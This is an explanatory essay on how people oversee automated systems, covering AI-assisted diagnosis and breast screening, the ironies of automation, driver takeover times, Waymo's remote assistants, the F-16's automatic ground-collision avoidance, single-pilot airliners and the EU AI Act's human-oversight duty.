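The physicians and GPT-5.4 nevertheless made different errors. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone. Nobody would have had to judge whose recommendation was better, because a plan can include both. Such plans might be wasteful, however, and the specialists' ratings would not show it, because they covered harm to patients and not cost. The researchers also calculated the combined scores afterwards and did not test this way of working in practice.

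### How the work was divided

Combining radiologists with AI looks better in the screening studies than combining humans with AI does in the studies of written cases, partly because the standard of comparison differs. The screening studies mostly compared AI-supported radiologists with radiologists alone, and by that standard Everett's and Wu's trials were successes too. The combination might look less favourable in breast screening if more studies tested AI alone.

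The division of work probably explains some of the rest. In the studies of written cases, physicians were responsible for the whole of every case and could accept or ignore the AI's suggestions, so the result depended on how well they judged its advice. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that seeing the AI's advice led physicians to correct between 35 and 47 percent of their wrong first diagnoses, depending on the physician. They corrected more diagnoses than they changed from right to wrong, but most of their errors remained.

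Both MASAI and PRAIM reduced how often radiologists had to weigh the AI's assessment against their own. In MASAI, the AI's score determined which examinations got a second reader. In PRAIM, radiologists read suspicious mammograms before the safety net could influence them, which helped keep their errors different from the AI's. When they disagreed about a mammogram, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

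Leaving that choice to individuals produces very uneven results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted almost all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30 percent at first to 12 percent by the second year. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right or stopped checking it carefully, and agreement alone cannot distinguish the two.

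The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed dividing cases more strictly between AI and clinicians. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he said that AI advice helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. He would let AI read the cases on which it is confident, give the rest to clinicians, and show them its advice only when they are unsure. This depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy, which is least certain for unfamiliar cases.

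No trial described here randomly varied how cases were divided between the same doctors and the same AI while also testing the AI alone. Everett and colleagues randomly varied only whether the AI or the physician gave the first opinion, which made no significant difference to the overall score. The evidence that dividing the work produces better teams is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

Breast screening also gives people time to use what they know. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 99 seconds on those that triggered the safety net, and they could settle disagreements later in a conference. A person who has to take over a moving vehicle may have only a few seconds to understand the situation and act.

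## Whether people can do their share in operation

A person responsible for a moving vehicle has to notice a problem, understand it and act before it is too late. If these steps take t₁, t₂ and t₃ seconds, the person can help only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ < time available

Shinde and colleagues propose a similar test for a driverless car's own fallback, which has to detect a fault, start a safe manoeuvre and finish it within a fixed time. Automation often makes people slower to detect a fault and start responding, because they were not doing the work when the problem began. But it can also give them more time, for example by stopping the vehicle.

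### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the operator's role in largely automatic factory processes and aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to eliminate them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. A more advanced system can therefore depend more on its operator.

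Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade without practice, and Bainbridge explained why this matters most during a takeover. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who has only watched for months may have become inexperienced again. When a reading then looks wrong, they cannot easily tell whether the process is faulty or they misjudged their last correction. This loss of skill leaves them less prepared for an emergency, which requires more skill than normal running.

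Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has to step in suddenly must make decisions without it.

Automation can hide a growing problem from its operators. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Two years earlier, Bainbridge had warned that automation can hide failures in this way and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

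If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Designers can make the computer work at a pace and by a method that people can follow, but this may sacrifice some of the performance that justified automating the task.

Bainbridge's article explains why the emergencies that remain after automation can be so hard for the people who face them. It is mainly an argument, with few measurements, and it does not show that automation makes systems more dangerous overall. Flying has become much safer since 1983, while cockpits have become more automated. Bainbridge also suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. Her remedies included regular periods of manual control and practice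 in simulators. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might therefore need the most spending on training.

### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge thought it impossible for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She cited the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s had people watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16 percent of these in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half hour. Her claim is too strong, since the watchers still caught most of the signals. But they had several signals every half hour, while a person supervising a good driverless car may wait months for one.

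Giving the watcher something to do does not always help. Bainbridge observed that people told to write down instrument readings can do so without noticing what the numbers are. She also advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airport X-ray machines avoid this problem by sometimes adding the image of a weapon to a harmless bag, which tests the screener without making the machine less reliable.

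Automation bias can affect even people who are paying attention. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Although both groups had accurate gauges, students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it noticed 97 percent of the same events.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI program. The least experienced radiologists were right 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. A supervisor whose accuracy drops this much when the machine is wrong offers little protection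 against its errors.

People also need to know how the automation behaves. In slides for a 2017 talk, Cummings reported asking 20 Boeing 737 pilots to name the three ways in which approach mode, an autopilot setting used to line up with the runway, disengages:

| Correct ways named | Pilots |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| One | 7 |
| Two | 3 |
| All three | 3 |

On average, the pilots knew roughly one of the three ways, and 14 named a way that does not exist. A pilot may handle a mode correctly in flight without being able to recall the facts about it, and the slides do not explain how Cummings chose the pilots. But a false belief is more worrying than a gap in memory, because a pilot who thinks a certain action will switch the mode off may take that action and wrongly assume the mode is off.

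Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, raise the same concern about nuclear early-warning systems, whose operators might defer to an opaque system instead of using their own judgement during a crisis. They add that well-designed automation could give leaders more time to decide. A human in the system is not a safeguard in itself, because the operator's time and understanding both depend on the design.

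### Taking over a moving car

In a partly automated car, the driver must watch the road constantly even though the car steers and brakes. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car asks. A 2019 analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to about 20 seconds, depending mainly on how urgent the situation was and whether the driver was holding a phone or another object.

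At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car covers a long distance in that time:

| Time to take over | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 81 metres |
| 5 seconds | 150 metres |
| 10 seconds | 300 metres |

The car needs about another 64 metres to stop (30² / (2 × 7)) if it slows by 7 metres per second every second, a typical figure for hard braking on a dry road.

Suppose the car detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. After five seconds, 50 metres remain. Even if the driver then brakes as hard as possible, the car hits the lorry at about 51 kilometres an hour. If the car had braked as soon as it detected the lorry, it would have stopped with 136 metres to spare. The collision happens because the car doesn't brake while it waits for the driver.

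Drivers with their hands on the wheel may still not be ready to drive. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off, enough time to travel more than a kilometre at motorway speed.

United Nations rules for automated lane keeping take some of this into account. When the car signals the driver to take over, it normally keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it can begin stopping after ten seconds, or sooner in a severe failure. The driver is then no longer the final safeguard, which departs considerably from the idea that people handle whatever the machine cannot.

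### Four ways to involve a person

Takeover on request is one of four common arrangements, which differ in how much time the person has and what they know when they have to act:

| Arrangement | Time the person has | Information the person has |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Often a few seconds, including the time to notice the problem | The whole scene, if they have been watching |
| Takeover on request | Around ten seconds, if the car recognises the problem early | An alarm, then whatever they can take in |
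| Remote assistance | As long as the vehicle can safely wait | Camera images and a specific question |
| Machine intervenes when the person fails | The machine acts without waiting | A continuous picture of the situation, because they were already in control |

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the weakness of continuous supervision. The car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. Uber disabled the car maker's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. The driver had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

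Federal investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision. But they blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seems to work. Uber had relied on a person to monitor an automated system, which people do poorly, after removing a machine that could have helped.

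### Remote assistance

A remote assistant does not have to watch for trouble, because the vehicle sends a request when it needs help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) described the company's assistants as advisers whose suggestions the car can accept or reject. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars, which is far too few to supervise them continuously.

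Waymo gave more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey sent the same day. Assistants may check whether a car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The cars also send requests in ambiguous situations where they could proceed anyway, and they usually resolve these before the assistant replies. Replies take seconds on average, and Waymo does not use assistants to avoid collisions. About half the assistants work in the Philippines, while a more experienced team in the United States handles crashes and other complex events. That team also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

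Other companies differ on whether remote staff can only advise a vehicle or also drive it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff cannot drive them remotely. If nobody answers a lorry's request, it should still be able to reach safety by itself, for instance by leaving the freeway. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office.

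All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, but Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on the time its assistants spend helping. If an average of 70 assistants are on duty around the clock, they work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. The cars make about 400,000 paid trips a week, so even assistants who were never idle could spend an average of only about 1 minute 46 seconds on each trip. The cars therefore do nearly all the driving without help, but these figures don't measure how much the help contributes to safety.

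*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record is partial evidence on this question, since it reflects whatever help the cars received. It does not show how safe the cars would be without assistants, or with fewer of them per car. *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, that fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty, though Waymo expects its cars to ask for help less often as the software improves.

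Remote assistance has three weaknesses that extra staff would only partly fix. The first is that assistants can help only if a car recognises that it needs help. Some of the Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes apparently did not, and California's motor vehicle department called these incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

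The answer can also be wrong, as when an assistant told a waiting car that a school bus with flashing lights was not one. The companies all told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB's account of that incident casts doubt on this. A car can reject a path that would hit something its sensors detect, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer it requested because it was unsure.

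Finally, many cars may request help at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. If 1,000 cars each send one question and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need about seven minutes to reach the last car. That delay is only a nuisance for cars waiting at the kerb, but it is dangerous for cars standing on a level crossing.

The division of labour is clearest in a collision. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an assistant in Michigan then called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The software had to handle the moments before impact alone, but a person could help afterwards.

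### A machine as the pilot's fallback

On American F-16 fighters, the pilot flies and the automatic ground-collision avoidance system is the fallback, which reverses the usual roles. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they become disoriented, concentrate too hard on a target or pass out in a tight turn. Earlier systems gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot act on.

The newer system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to pull up, the system rolls the wings level and climbs, then gives control back to the pilot. Its designers ranked avoiding a crash third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots would be tempted to switch off a system that kept interrupting deliberate low flying.

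The US Air Force began using the system in 2014 and by the early 2020s had credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived at supersonic speed until the system pulled it up. In these saves the pilot had already failed to respond and the ground was seconds away, so they are unusually direct evidence of a machine's value, though not of how often the system fails.

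This arrangement avoids most of Bainbridge's ironies. The pilot keeps practising and knows what the aircraft is doing, and nobody has to watch a machine for hours. It works so well partly because the machine's task is narrow. The ground does not move, the map is reliable and pilots almost never want to hit the ground. Automatic emergency braking gives car drivers similar protection, although other vehicles are harder to predict than terrain. Rueß and Burton note that such braking has to work without human help because people cannot react fast enough.

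The arrangement also gives up much of what automation can offer. The person still does all the routine work, and the automation corrects mistakes only when they are about to cause a crash. A driverless taxi company could not use this arrangement, since its cars have no driver.

### Airliners with fewer pilots

Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that two can always be at the controls. Airlines and manufacturers have considered letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and eventually having only one pilot on board. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the results of a research project on both ideas. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls during the cruise was as safe as flying with two.

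If the pilot at the controls falls ill or falls asleep, the aircraft has to detect this and wake the other pilot. People are often slow and confused for some minutes after waking, and the second pilot would also have missed what led up to the emergency. A lone pilot has nobody to catch a wrong setting, and even a visit to the toilet leaves the controls unattended.

EASA's conclusion concerns what the evidence can establish about today's cockpits, and is not a finding that such flights would be dangerous. Better monitoring of the pilot and more capable automation could change that conclusion, and some small aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot cannot. But a system able to fly safely while the resting pilot wakes up would have to do much of the second pilot's job. The case for a smaller crew therefore depends on replacing some human expertise, even if its supporters describe the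 new equipment as an assistant.

### The legal duty to oversee AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop it safely. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

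These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply or road traffic management, and a year later for AI in certain regulated products. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside the Act's direct requirements and have their own safety laws. When the EU adds rules on AI to those laws, it has to take Article 14 into account.

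Critics object that a duty of oversight can make a person responsible without giving them real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the company or the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. After the Uber crash, prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

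The case fits Elish's argument only in part, because the operator could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had chosen an arrangement that made such lapses likely. Blaming an operator is much less reasonable if the operator cannot see the machine's fault or is given control only two seconds before a crash. Telling overseers about automation bias does not solve this problem, since people can know about a bias and still have it.

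Wood's comparison with dog handlers justifies blaming the person only if they had the chance to learn how the system behaves and the power to hold it back. A remote worker who first sees a vehicle when its question appears on a screen has much less of both than a dog handler, so more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the question and trained the worker.

Defenders of oversight can reply that companies can design it well and test whether it works. Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, has proposed that government agencies show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so. Shinde and colleagues suggest introducing faults to test a car's automatic fallback. A company could test its human overseers in a similar way, by inserting simulated faults into ordinary shifts without warning and recording how many the overseers notice, how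 long they take and whether they choose a safe response.

If overseers handled all of 60 such faults correctly, the company could be 95 percent confident that they fail on fewer than about 5 percent of faults of that kind. The tests would have to be independent and as rare and surprising as real failures, or they would overstate the overseers' performance. They also could not include faults that nobody had imagined. Article 14 sets no required detection rate or response time, so a company might meet its wording by providing a trained person and a stop button, without showing that the person would press the button in time.

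### When each arrangement is defensible

Continuous human supervision is defensible when tests under realistic conditions confirm that people can notice and correct a failure in the time available. Short sessions, frequent active work and a camera that detects inattention all help. Supervision is easier to justify for trained staff testing a prototype than for customers who bought a car partly so that they wouldn't have to concentrate. Automatic braking should stay on in either case.

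A vehicle that asks its driver to take over has to detect early when it is reaching its limits, keep itself safe until the driver has understood the situation, and cope if nobody responds. Drivers should be allowed to look away only if the vehicle can do all this. A takeover is then mainly a way to continue the journey, and safety does not depend on a fast human reaction.

Remote assistance suits problems that can wait. The vehicle must detect them reliably, stop somewhere safe and show the assistant enough of the scene to resolve them. When a wrong answer from the assistant could kill someone, a second assistant or a cautious default is worth the delay. A company must also have enough staff for a day when most of the fleet needs help at once, or a way to keep the waiting cars from causing harm.

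A machine should be able to overrule a person when the danger is clear, the correct response is simple and there is no time to ask. Its false alarms must be rare enough that people leave it switched on, and an unnecessary intervention must do little damage. This arrangement is the easiest of the four to defend, but it does the least to reduce the person's workload.

Some processes may not allow any safe arrangement. Bainbridge held that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.
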